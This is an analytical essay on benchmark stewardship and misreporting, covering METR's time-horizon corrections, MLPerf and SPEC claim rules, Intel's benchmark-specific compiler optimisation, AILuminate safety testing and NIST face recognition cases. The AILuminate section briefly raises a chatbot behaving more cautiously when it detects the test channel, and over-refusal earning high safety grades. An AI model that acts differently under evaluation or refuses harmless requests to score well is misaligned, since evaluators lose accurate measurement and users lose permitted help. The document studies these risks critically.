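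By then METR had released a revised test. Time Horizon 1.1 came out on 29 January, a week after Kwa's note, with more tasks and different software for running them. METR (2026) also changed or removed some old tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or that models could easily cheat on. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before:

| Model | Change in 50% horizon |
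|---|---|
| One version of GPT-4 | Down 57% |
| Another version of GPT-4 | Down 35% |
| GPT-5 | Up 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3½ hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Up 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes |

Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. But the estimates for older models in the table fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which means the time horizon multiplies by about 6.9 each year instead of 4.6. METR kept the old results available and labelled both versions, so readers can avoid comparing a GPT-4 figure from one with a GPT-5 figure from the other. METR's embeddable chart has the same labels.

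METR made its next correction on 3 March. It had mistakenly included an extra penalty when fitting its curves, and removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions. A 20% cut would take about an hour off a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The mistake was substantial, but small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published for Opus 4.5.

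In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. At the time, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it told readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The notice was honest, but it meant METR could no longer say much about the models people most wanted to compare.

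### What outsiders found in the data

METR keeps many of its tasks private but publishes the results and the analysis code. Outsiders can therefore test its conclusions, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench.

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added that uncertainty to the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than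 they are and could change the trend itself.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They re-estimated the horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a much larger improvement.

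*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also argues that the results fit steady exponential growth and accelerating growth equally well, even though these lead to very different forecasts. It adds that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's method doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The tenfold figure comes from a different statistical model with its own assumptions, so it isn't a simple correction. Still, Kwa had already called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought," and it is weaker evidence about reliability than its place on the chart suggests.

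### Coverage after the corrections

METR can correct the number because it still runs the test, but it can't control how others describe the chart, and some descriptions remained imprecise after Kwa's note. On 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. If a model's horizon doubled from two hours to four, its success rate on two-hour tasks would rise from 50% to 67%, a large improvement that few people would call twice as good.

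Some writers kept a caveat in the text but not in the headline. Donahue (2026) used the title *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* but explains in the text that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model runs.

Other writers passed on the warnings. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, wrote in April that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon." Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. She gave the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and said she didn't take the exact figure literally, but still concluded that her forecast had been too low. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), an October paper on autonomous AI, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet's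 horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes along with the success rate for each, the date of the estimate and the version of the test.

METR published its latest results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

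The headline and opening of that article leave out the success rate, so "can finish" sounds like a guarantee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) never mentions the rate, although it reports that people often misinterpreted the original chart. Both articles also say the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is much closer to the estimate from Time Horizon 1.1, so METR's careful version labels had been lost.

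Both articles' headlines did, however, mention the weaker results on judgement. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

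These articles suggest which warnings spread most easily, but there are too few of them to show whether misreadings have become rarer. "AI is weaker at judgement" fits into a headline more easily than "half the time, on tidy software tasks, compared with a contractor". METR could help by always giving the success rate with the hours, though others wouldn't have to do the same.

Kwa considered the trend more important than any model's exact horizon, and so far it has been faster than the paper projected. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes just over two doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon in the summer of 2027. Even at the original seven months per doubling, they would reach it in early 2028, before the paper's projected range begins.

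Companies' own data suggest that models can do much less at work than the benchmark implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figures and 41 times Google's. However, Naam estimated those benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability, so the comparison tests that extrapolation as well as METR's measure.

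Part of the gap may also come from whose times are used to set the task lengths. If the companies used the times of experienced employees, METR's finding about contractors could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Impossible requests, an objection Naam also discusses, could explain more. If over a fifth of employees' requests were impossible at every length, no model could reach 80% success even on the shortest requests, and every model's 80% horizon would be zero however good it was at the rest.

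## MLPerf and the use of trademark to police claims

MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf, claims some control over how companies describe their scores, whereas METR can't control how others describe its chart. MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark and lets companies advertise with the name only if they follow its rules on labels, footnotes and comparisons.

MLPerf is a family of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. It began in 2018, and MLCommons, which releases the results, now has more than 125 members and affiliates, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*. A training score is the time a system needs to train a particular model to a set level of quality. An inference score measures how quickly a system runs a trained model, for example in queries answered per second. Both scores describe a whole system, including its software,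 on one task, but a chip company would like customers to read them as proof that its chips are faster in general.

### How a score becomes official

MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone uses a mathematically identical model and the same training procedure, and can change only certain settings. Differences in training time should then come from the hardware and how well the software uses it. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that companies in the open division can change the model and the method but must keep the same data and quality measure. If a company finds a smaller model that reaches the same accuracy in half the time, it can report that in the open division, but the result doesn't show that its chips are twice as fast. Each result also has a label showing whether the system is available, a preview or a research project.

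*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) and *MLPerf HPC* (2021), which covers the version for supercomputers, describe how a company gets an official result:

1. MLCommons settles the tests, rules and deadlines for the round.
2. The company runs the tests on its own system and submits the scores with its code, its logs and a description of the system. In the inference tests it uses an MLPerf program called LoadGen, which can check whether anyone has altered its code.
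3. In the supercomputer tests, automatic scripts check the files for breaches of the rules.
4. The submitters review one another's code and results.
5. MLCommons publishes the results under a version number.

A chip maker has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in a rival's submission, and MLPerf lets it read the rival's code. In the supercomputer tests, a company can also borrow a rival's training settings during the review and rerun its own code with them, so it doesn't lose just because it chose poor settings.

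The version number matters because the tests change. Version 5.1 of the inference tests, from September 2025, added a reasoning model and replaced an old text-summarising model with a newer one on the same data. Version 6.0 followed in April 2026, and version 6.0 of the training tests in June. (Mistakes happen even in official announcements. MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026) reissued the June press release on the same day because it had misspelt the names of two companies.)

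### The rules for advertisements

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* cover anyone who publishes a score, whether or not they took part in a round. A company that ran the tests privately can publish its result, but it must put the word "unverified" next to every score and add the sentence "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." It also has to wait until two weeks after the official results for that version come out.

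The text of any claim must name the organisation, the system, the benchmark and its version. A legible footnote must give the division, the result's date, source and identification number, and a trademark notice. A company may compare MLPerf scores only with other MLPerf scores from the same benchmark and scenario, and only if MLCommons lists the versions as compatible. It must point out any difference in division, category, verification or number of chips.

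The rules on electricity use are the strictest. Chip makers publish a rated power for each chip, but a working server also powers its memory, fans and other parts. MLCommons therefore bars submitters from dividing a score by the rated power, and allows only power measured by its own method. Its guidelines include an example with two invented companies, and the last two rows here show what the rule prevents:

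| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 1,000 | 900 |
| Rated power of the chip | 250 watts | 150 watts |
| Measured power of the system | 500 watts | 400 watts |
| Frames per second per rated watt | 4 | 6 |
| Frames per second per measured watt | 2 | 2.25 |

Company 2 looks 50% more efficient when the comparison uses rated power, but its lead falls to 12.5% with measured power. Only two of the 27 submitters to version 5.1 measured power, which rules out efficiency claims for the other 25. The guidelines are less clear for outsiders, because another passage lets people use power rating if they explain the basis of the comparison.

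Suppose a chip company called Kestrel publishes this advertisement:

> The Kestrel K2 is 30% faster than the Heron H9 in MLPerf and uses half the power.

Kestrel ran one inference test in its own laboratory and never submitted the result. Heron's score is official. The claim about power comes from the ratings of the two chips, and neither company measured its system's power by MLCommons' method. A compliant version would read:

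> Kestrel achieved an unverified score of 26,000 tokens per second on the MLPerf® Inference v5.1 Llama 2 70B benchmark, using an 8-chip K2 server. Heron achieved a verified score of 20,000 tokens per second on the same benchmark, using an 8-chip H9 server. Both results are for the offline scenario in the Available category of the Closed division.\*
>
> \*Kestrel: MLPerf® v5.1 Inference Closed Llama 2 70B offline. Result not verified by MLCommons Association. Heron: same benchmark, result 5.1-0099, retrieved from the MLCommons website on 6 October 2025.

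The footnote would also need the trademark notice and a standard warning that unverified results may have used different methods. The claim about power would be cut. Readers would then know which test Kestrel ran and that nobody else checked the result. They still wouldn't know how the K2 did on the other tests, because companies can choose which ones to run, and the rules don't require them to advertise the ones they lost.

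Even MLCommons has made a mistake in using the format. One of its example sentences describes a result from version 0.7 of the training tests, but its footnote cites version 0.5 of the inference tests.

### Penalties and the limits of a trademark

Anyone can report a breach. MLCommons' executive director and the heads of the relevant working group decide whether one occurred, and the working group can vote if they and the company don't agree on a remedy. The company has three business days to take the material down after MLCommons notifies it. MLCommons can also demand a public correction, issue its own statement, or ban the company from future rounds. If a company keeps breaking the rules, MLCommons can permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

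A trademark may give MLCommons less control than these rules suggest. American law generally lets people use a trademarked name to refer truthfully to the owner's product, as a car reviewer does with "Ford." A company that has never signed an agreement with MLCommons might therefore be free to publish a true score without the footnote. Publishing a false or misleading score is riskier, since it could also break advertising law. MLCommons has the most power over companies that take part in the rounds, because it can exclude them without going to court.

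### SPEC, the older model

MLCommons lets outsiders use its name only "in a factual and non-trademark manner." The same phrase appears in the trademark policy of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Hewlett-Packard, Sun and two other computer makers founded SPEC as a nonprofit in 1988 to produce fair tests of computer speed. In its rules for members, SPEC (2024) says its trademarks are meant to "promote confidence in the metrics, and prevent misrepresentation of them."

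SPEC's fair use rules, last updated in May (SPEC, 2026), resemble those for MLPerf. A claim must give each score's source and retrieval date, and it may not compare scores from different SPEC benchmarks or from different major releases of one benchmark. This kind of policing is limited, because the rules require the basis of a comparison to be clear but not sensible. A company can, for example, claim the best score among computers with Art Deco paint.

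Researchers have more freedom and can publish results that don't meet SPEC's technical requirements if they say so clearly, for instance by adding "(nc)" for non-compliant after the score. SPEC also lets companies publish labeled estimates for some benchmarks, but it bans estimates of energy use in the 2026 version of its processor benchmark.

SPEC's committees normally review results in two-week cycles. The main reviewer shouldn't work for a company whose technology affected the score. A company whose result fails can appeal to a steering committee and then to the board. For benchmarks that don't require a review before publication, any member can demand the full details of a published score within ten working days, and those details then become public. If SPEC finds that a result it has published broke the rules, it replaces the scores with "NC" and states the reason at the top of the page,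 but it never deletes the page.

### The Intel compiler

In 2024 SPEC added a warning to a large group of results for Intel processors. The results came from tests built with versions of Intel's compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC ruled that the compiler used prior knowledge of one test's code and data to speed up that test in a way that would help few other programs. SPEC's rules allow optimisations only if they help a wider class of work than the benchmark itself.

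Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports more than 2,600 invalidated results. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports more than 2,500, up from "over 2000" in the site's report the day before. Most were for Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server processors.

Tom's Hardware, citing the website Phoronix, reports that the optimisation could raise the overall score by 9%. Because that score is the geometric mean of ten tests, a single test would have to run 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, times as fast to raise it that much. For a server that the manufacturer xFusion tested in 2023, SPEC (2023) lists a score of 604 on the affected test and a geometric mean of 385 across all ten. If those results included a speed-up of that size, the test score would have been about 255 without it, and the mean about 353.

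ServeTheHome found the same pattern when it compared a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server from the affected group with a Dell server that had a newer, slightly faster Intel processor and a later compiler. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten tests and clearly slower on the one that the old compiler had targeted.

Tom's Hardware describes the results as "effectively" invalidated, but SPEC did less than its own procedure for broken rules allows. It left the scores visible "for historical reference" instead of replacing them with "NC," and said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation. SPEC's note doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that server makers such as xFusion had submitted results using Intel's compiler and may not have known what it did.

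The warning also came late, after Intel had removed the optimisation from the compiler version that most companies used for Intel's next generation of processors. ServeTheHome suspects that people had found and discussed the problem some time earlier. If so, private pressure may have led Intel to change the compiler before the public warning, but buyers had been comparing inflated scores in the meantime.

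### Enforcement and costs at MLCommons

There is little public evidence that MLCommons has punished anyone for a misleading claim. Its guidelines list the penalties but no cases. Companies may obey the rules, or MLCommons may settle complaints quietly or rarely act. A request to correct a blog post would leave no public trace if the company complied. SPEC keeps bad results online with an explanation, which is better in this respect because outsiders can count them.

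The system also takes a lot of work to run. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* thanks staff from Nvidia, Dell, AMD and the smaller company Krai for creating new tests, and the people who led the review, ran the computers and wrote the press release. Companies that compete on MLPerf therefore help write it. This would be a serious conflict of interest if one company did it alone, but rivals can object to each other's proposals.

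Only MLCommons members and organisations with a test partner agreement can submit results for review. SPEC is more open, since anyone with a licence can submit, and non-members usually pay $500 for each published result, according to SPEC's *Submitting OSG Benchmark Results*. Some small submitters still meet MLCommons' requirement. The 27 submitters to version 5.1 included the University of Florida and one individual.

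Some large companies that design AI chips don't take part. Neither Amazon nor Cerebras was among the 27. The inference tests date from 2019, but AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors, was taking part in only its fourth inference round in April 2026, according to *Posts by Poovaiah Palangappa*. A buyer can't tell whether an absent company has slow chips, too few engineers to spare or no interest in the tests. MLCommons can't make anyone take part, but it lets outsiders who own the hardware test it and publish an unverified score.

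### AILuminate, a safety test under the same kind of rules

MLCommons has since applied this model to the safety of chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) tests a chatbot with requests designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. The requests cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and bad medical or financial advice. A group of specialised language models judges the answers, and people check a small share. The chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-point scale from "Poor" to "Excellent."

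Ghosh and colleagues say that a grade applies only to the hazards and uses the benchmark covers. Each test is a single request and reply, so the benchmark can't detect problems that develop over a long conversation. They also warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety." A customer who sees a chatbot graded "Very Good" at safety may well assume the grade covers more than this.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* have stricter rules on publication than those for MLPerf:

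| Test | How it works | Who may publish the result |
|---|---|---|
| Demo prompts | A small set for companies learning to test | Nobody |
| Offline practice test | Full practice set and an open-source evaluator | Nobody |
| Online practice test | The same private evaluator as the official test | Nobody |
| Official benchmark | MLCommons runs it | Anyone, once MLCommons has published the grade |

A company that quotes an official grade must name the chatbot, the language and the version of the benchmark, and may not compare the grade with a score from any other safety test. The required footnote includes the retrieval date and the trademark notice, but not the warning that a good grade doesn't guarantee safety, which would do more to prevent misunderstanding than the trademark notice does.

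### A high rating with close ties

MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts and evaluator secret so that developers can't train on them. Developers who had the evaluator could also build it into their chatbot and block every answer it would mark down. Largely because of such precautions, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity under its rating system, BenchRisk. The private set of the original ARC-AGI puzzles comes second with 52, and no other benchmark among the 26 gets more than 28. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam get 11, and GPQA gets 5.

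The rating measures the precautions a benchmark takes, not how long it has lasted. McGregor and colleagues list ways a benchmark can mislead people, and calculate the risk of each by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like may learn to beat it. This has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1, so the risk is 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which the raters think lowers the likelihood to 0.3. The risk falls to 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference of 0.56. These numbers are expert judgements. The team compared a few older benchmarks to see whether the ratings predicted how fast scores rose, but had only seven suitable cases, too few for a conclusion.

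Six of the BenchRisk paper's 11 authors also helped write the paper on AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark. BenchRisk grew out of a list of problems and fixes that MLCommons' working groups had collected while building AILuminate and its predecessor. AILuminate therefore scored well on a list that included problems its own builders had set out to solve. McGregor and colleagues mark the shared authorship in their results and acknowledge that the method probably favours the benchmarks they scored early. But when MLCommons cited the score of 75 in April 2026, it called BenchRisk "an independent framework" and didn't mention the overlap.

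The raters didn't simply favor their own work. AILuminate's predecessor got 21 for longevity, and BBQ, a social bias test that also shares an author with BenchRisk, got zero. AILuminate probably deserves a place near the top because most of the other benchmarks publish their questions. Its exact score of 75 is less certain, because when five of the paper's authors separately assessed BBQ, they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 out of a possible 1).

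### Replacing the prompts

Secret prompts also become outdated as chatbots improve. In April 2026 MLCommons announced a system for replacing them, which it planned to build that year. This commitment is unusual, because most safety benchmark developers interviewed about their work had planned no updates.

MLCommons will decide which prompts to replace partly by item response theory, a method that designers of school and medical exams use to study individual questions. In a common version, the chance that a system with ability θ passes a prompt is:

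P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Suppose a is 1.5 and two chatbots have abilities of 3 and 4. On an easy prompt of difficulty 0, they pass 98.9% and 99.8% of the time, so their results give almost no evidence about which is better. On a prompt of difficulty 3.5, they pass 32% and 68% of the time.

Replacing easy prompts makes sense for ranking chatbots but is riskier for judging whether one is safe. If every chatbot now refuses to explain how to make a bomb, that prompt no longer separates them, but people still need to know if a future model starts to answer it. MLCommons plans to check after each change that the prompts still cover all 12 hazards and a range of difficulties. This should help, provided MLCommons keeps some prompts that nearly every chatbot passes.

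The plan also calls for recruiting prompt writers more widely, recording who wrote each prompt and why MLCommons chose it, and having people review answers that are hard for the automatic evaluator to judge. Better records would settle how the first version's prompts were written. MLCommons describes the 24,000 prompts as "human-authored," but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to produce their data.

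MLCommons also needs permission from AI companies to send thousands of harmful requests without setting off their abuse detectors, so it sends them through approved channels. A company that knows which channel carries the test could make its chatbot more cautious there, and MLCommons doesn't explain in its announcement how it would detect this.

### Unofficial results as criticism

The ban on unofficial AILuminate results sensibly stops a company from practising until it gets a good grade, then advertising that grade without ever taking the official test. But the ban makes no exception for researchers. Suppose a university team runs the practice test and finds that the evaluator passes answers that doctors consider dangerous. The team could criticise the method in general terms, but MLCommons' rules would forbid it to publish the results as evidence. Trademark law might not support MLCommons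 against a truthful critic, but a small research group may not want to risk a legal dispute.

The ban also conflicts with one of AILuminate's stated purposes, since Ghosh and colleagues list "independent third-party verification" among its uses. Outsiders learned much of what they know about other benchmarks' faults from results that no steward had approved. FutureHouse checked the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, Stanford researchers reran MMLU to check companies' scores, and Cohere submitted the same model twice to Chatbot Arena. A ban like AILuminate's could have discouraged all three.

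MLCommons already has a milder rule in MLPerf's "unverified" label. It could let researchers publish practice results with that label and keep the official prompts secret. SPEC's exception for research works in much the same way. Some companies would probably advertise unverified safety grades, and some readers would ignore the label. MLCommons could reduce this risk by allowing unofficial results in research but not in advertisements.

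### From speed to safety

Rules on names, versions and footnotes work equally well for a speed test and a safety test, but MLPerf's way of checking scores is harder to apply to a safety test. A buyer who doubts an MLPerf result can borrow the machine, run the same public software and time it. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts and evaluator private, so a buyer has to trust MLCommons that the grade is right.

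MLPerf's training tests also require the model to reach a set level of quality, because a computer could otherwise finish sooner by producing a worse model. AILuminate measures how well a chatbot resists hazardous requests, so one that refused every request, including harmless ones, would probably get an excellent grade. Buyers would need a separate test of usefulness to notice the over-refusal.

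Companies also have different incentives in speed tests and safety tests. In a speed test, one chip maker's gain is usually another's loss, so rivals have a reason to check each other's results. AI companies compete on safety grades as well, but they could all benefit from a test that makes chatbots in general look safe. Staff from Google, Meta, Cohere and other AI companies helped write the AILuminate paper, along with academics, safety specialists and an official from the European Commission's AI Office. Nothing in the paper shows that the companies softened the test. But scrutiny by competitors, which MLPerf relies on heavily, offers less protection against a standard that is too easy for everyone.

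## Government testing, official standards and advertising law

MLCommons can bar a company from its tests but can't fine it for false advertising. NIST, a US government agency, tests face recognition software on photographs that the vendors have never seen. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against companies that make false or unsupported claims. NIST has little control over how vendors advertise their results, but the FTC has used those results as evidence against one vendor.

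### How NIST tests face recognition software

NIST tests face recognition software separately on its two main jobs. One-to-one verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport. One-to-many identification searches a gallery of photographs for an unknown face, as when police have a picture of a suspect. The testing programme, formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

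NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) sets the terms for the one-to-many tests. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain the rest of the procedure:

1. The developer signs the agreement and accepts that NIST will publish the results under its name.
2. It sends NIST encrypted, compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing how it works.
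3. NIST runs the software on a few sample images to confirm that it gives the same output as on the developer's own computers.
4. NIST runs it on the real test photographs. The software may not contact any outside server. If it tries, NIST stops all the organisation's tests and deletes its reports.
5. NIST publishes the error rates.

A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software. It can't see a poor result and then keep it private, as companies can with unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. It also has to wait four months between submissions, partly because NIST wants to limit how fast developers can tune their software to the test. Meta tried 27 variants on Arena in about a month, which would take almost nine years at NIST's pace.

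Few private groups could assemble the photographs NIST uses to test face recognition software. NIST reports that the main set in one edition of its one-to-many tests had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. Developers never see this set. NIST also gives them no training images, because it says customers nearly always use the software without adapting it to their own photographs.

The agreement lets vendors submit software that is not for sale or in use anywhere, so a vendor can still earn a rank with one algorithm and sell another. Arena had to deal with the same problem after Meta launched Llama 4.

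### Two error rates

The software gives every pair of photographs a similarity score. Whoever uses it chooses a threshold, and the software declares a match if the score reaches that threshold. It can then go wrong in two ways:

- The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold.
- The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above it.

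Suppose four same-person pairs score 95, 88, 74 and 61, and five different-person pairs score 70, 52, 40, 33 and 21. With a threshold of 60, the software accepts all four same-person pairs but also one different-person pair, so the false non-match rate is 0% and the false match rate is 20%. With a threshold of 72, it rejects all five different-person pairs but also the same-person pair that scored 61, so the false non-match rate rises to 25% and the false match rate falls to 0%.

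A vendor can reduce false matches by missing more genuine pairs, or the reverse, so "99% accurate" means little without the threshold. NIST therefore fixes the false match rate, often at one in a million, sets each algorithm's threshold to produce that rate, and compares how many genuine pairs the algorithms miss.

### What "ranked first by NIST" leaves out

In March 2020 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, published one-to-one results for about 200 algorithms. Here are four of them, with the share of genuine pairs each one missed and its rank:

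| Photographs (false match rate) | Yitu | VisionLabs | Vocord | Trueface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photos (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.26%, 1st | 0.36%, 4th | 0.53%, 10th | 43.21%, 182nd |
| Visa photos (1 in 10,000) | 0.03%, 1st | 0.07%, 4th | 0.12%, 10th | 0.69%, 118th |
| Mugshots (1 in 100,000) | 0.66%, 34th | 0.31%, 6th | 0.61%, 30th | 1.19%, 90th |
| Visa photo against border photo (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.64%, 9th | 0.45%, 3rd | 5.20%, 144th | 2.97%, 120th |
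| "Wild" photos, such as press pictures (1 in 10,000) | 3.25%, 77th | 2.82%, 20th | 2.80%, 11th | 6.14%, 137th |

Yitu could truthfully have advertised first place, although a competitor could have pointed out that 76 algorithms did better on wild photos. The threshold matters as much as the photographs. On the same visa pairs, Trueface's algorithm missed fewer than one in a hundred at the looser threshold and more than four in ten at the stricter one.

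Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On wild photos, the fifth-place algorithm missed 2.76% of genuine pairs, only half a percentage point less than Yitu's in 77th place. The visa test has on the order of 10,000 genuine pairs, and first and fourth place there may be no more than a few dozen pairs apart.

In 2019 NIST began to sort the algorithms on its website by their average rank across several kinds of photographs, to reward software that did well on all of them. Four columns in NIST's sorting rule correspond roughly to the first, third, fourth and fifth rows above. VisionLabs's ranks in those rows add up to 33 and Yitu's to 121, so Yitu falls well behind despite having the best visa result.

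The date matters because both the competitors and the test change. In early 2019 NIST replaced its mugshot collection with one that had fewer mislabelled people, and the measured error rates fell substantially. A vendor that compared its new score with a rival's from 2018 would have taken credit for NIST's corrections. The main results page lists only each developer's two latest algorithms, so a better old one can disappear. NIST keeps the earlier editions online and begins each new one with a list of changes, which is more than most language model benchmarks offer.

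The pattern hasn't changed much since. In the March 2026 edition, one algorithm from the American company ROC ranked from fourth to 14th depending on the photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

### Clearview AI's "unmistakable validation"

Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces, had collected more than 10 billion photographs from the web by October 2021. That month it received its first NIST results and said in a press release that they verified the accuracy of its "revolutionary platform." Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, called them "an unmistakable validation" of the platform.

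Clearview's results were good, but they came from the one-to-one test. Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing* (2021) quotes the *New York Times*, which pointed out that this test didn't measure how well the software could find an unknown face among 10 billion.

The difference is large. If a search simply compares the suspect's photograph with every photograph in the gallery, the expected number of false matches is the size of the gallery times the false match rate. At a rate of one in a million, a gallery of 10 billion would produce about 10,000 false matches per search. An algorithm can be excellent at checking passports and still bury a detective in lookalikes. (Some search software works differently, and a police user would probably set a stricter threshold, but then the software would miss more genuine matches.)

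The press release also claimed that Clearview ranked in the top five worldwide for mugshots, but Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* put it 11th. Ton-That told the site that Clearview was still rolling out the tested algorithm, so the results didn't yet apply to all its customers.

He also gave two reasons for choosing the one-to-one test: until that August, NIST had required developers to pass it before they could enter the search test, and it was the only one that broke results down by race. Clearview took the search test soon afterwards and reported that it had come first in the United States and in the top ten worldwide in every category, with 99.85% accuracy on a gallery of 12 million mugshots. That is much better evidence for a search product, although the gallery was still about 800 times smaller than Clearview's own.

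NIST's agreement for the one-to-many tests lets developers use their results as they like, provided they include the address of the test's website and a sentence saying that the results "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system, product, service, or company." Clearview's press release about the one-to-one test includes neither. The agreement sets no penalty for leaving them out and has no rules on comparisons, so it gives NIST much less control over advertisements than MLCommons claims through its trademark.

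### The IntelliVision case

IntelliVision made face recognition software for products such as home security systems. Between 2018 and 2024 it advertised "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" and "zero gender or racial bias," according to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, an account of the case by the law firm Faegre Drinker. It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces and that photographs or videos couldn't fool the software.

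In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of making these claims without supporting evidence. NIST's public results were useful because the company had submitted its own algorithms, which NIST had listed by name since at least 2020. The FTC said in its complaint that none of them was among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of 19 December 2023.

Software ranked outside the top 100 may still be accurate enough for some uses. In the 2020 visa results, the algorithms ranked around 100th missed roughly 2.3% of genuine pairs, which might be fine for a house alarm. But they missed about nine times as many as the leader, so it would be hard to say they had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC had to show only that the company's claim lacked support, and a public ranking is well suited to testing a claim about relative accuracy.

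The claim of zero bias could also be checked. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm's error rates for people of different ages, sexes and regions of birth, and divides the worst rate by the best. This exposes differences that an accuracy figure would hide. For example, if an algorithm wrongly matched 0.001% of pairs in one group and 0.1% in another, a vendor could say the algorithm was at least 99.9% correct for both, but people in the second group would be falsely matched 100 times as often.

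IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's order prohibits the company from misrepresenting how accurate its software is, how well it works for different groups, and whether it can detect a fake face. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that the company also needs "competent and reliable testing" to support such claims. The FTC made the order final in January 2025.

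The case could make a vendor with weak software less willing to submit it to NIST, since the results can end up in a complaint. But avoiding NIST's tests offers limited protection. In *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies*, on the FTC's blog, Ensor (2024) reminds businesses that they need evidence for a claim at the time they make it. A vendor whose software nobody has tested may not have that evidence.

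### The Workado case

In April 2025 the FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found the tool 53% accurate, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

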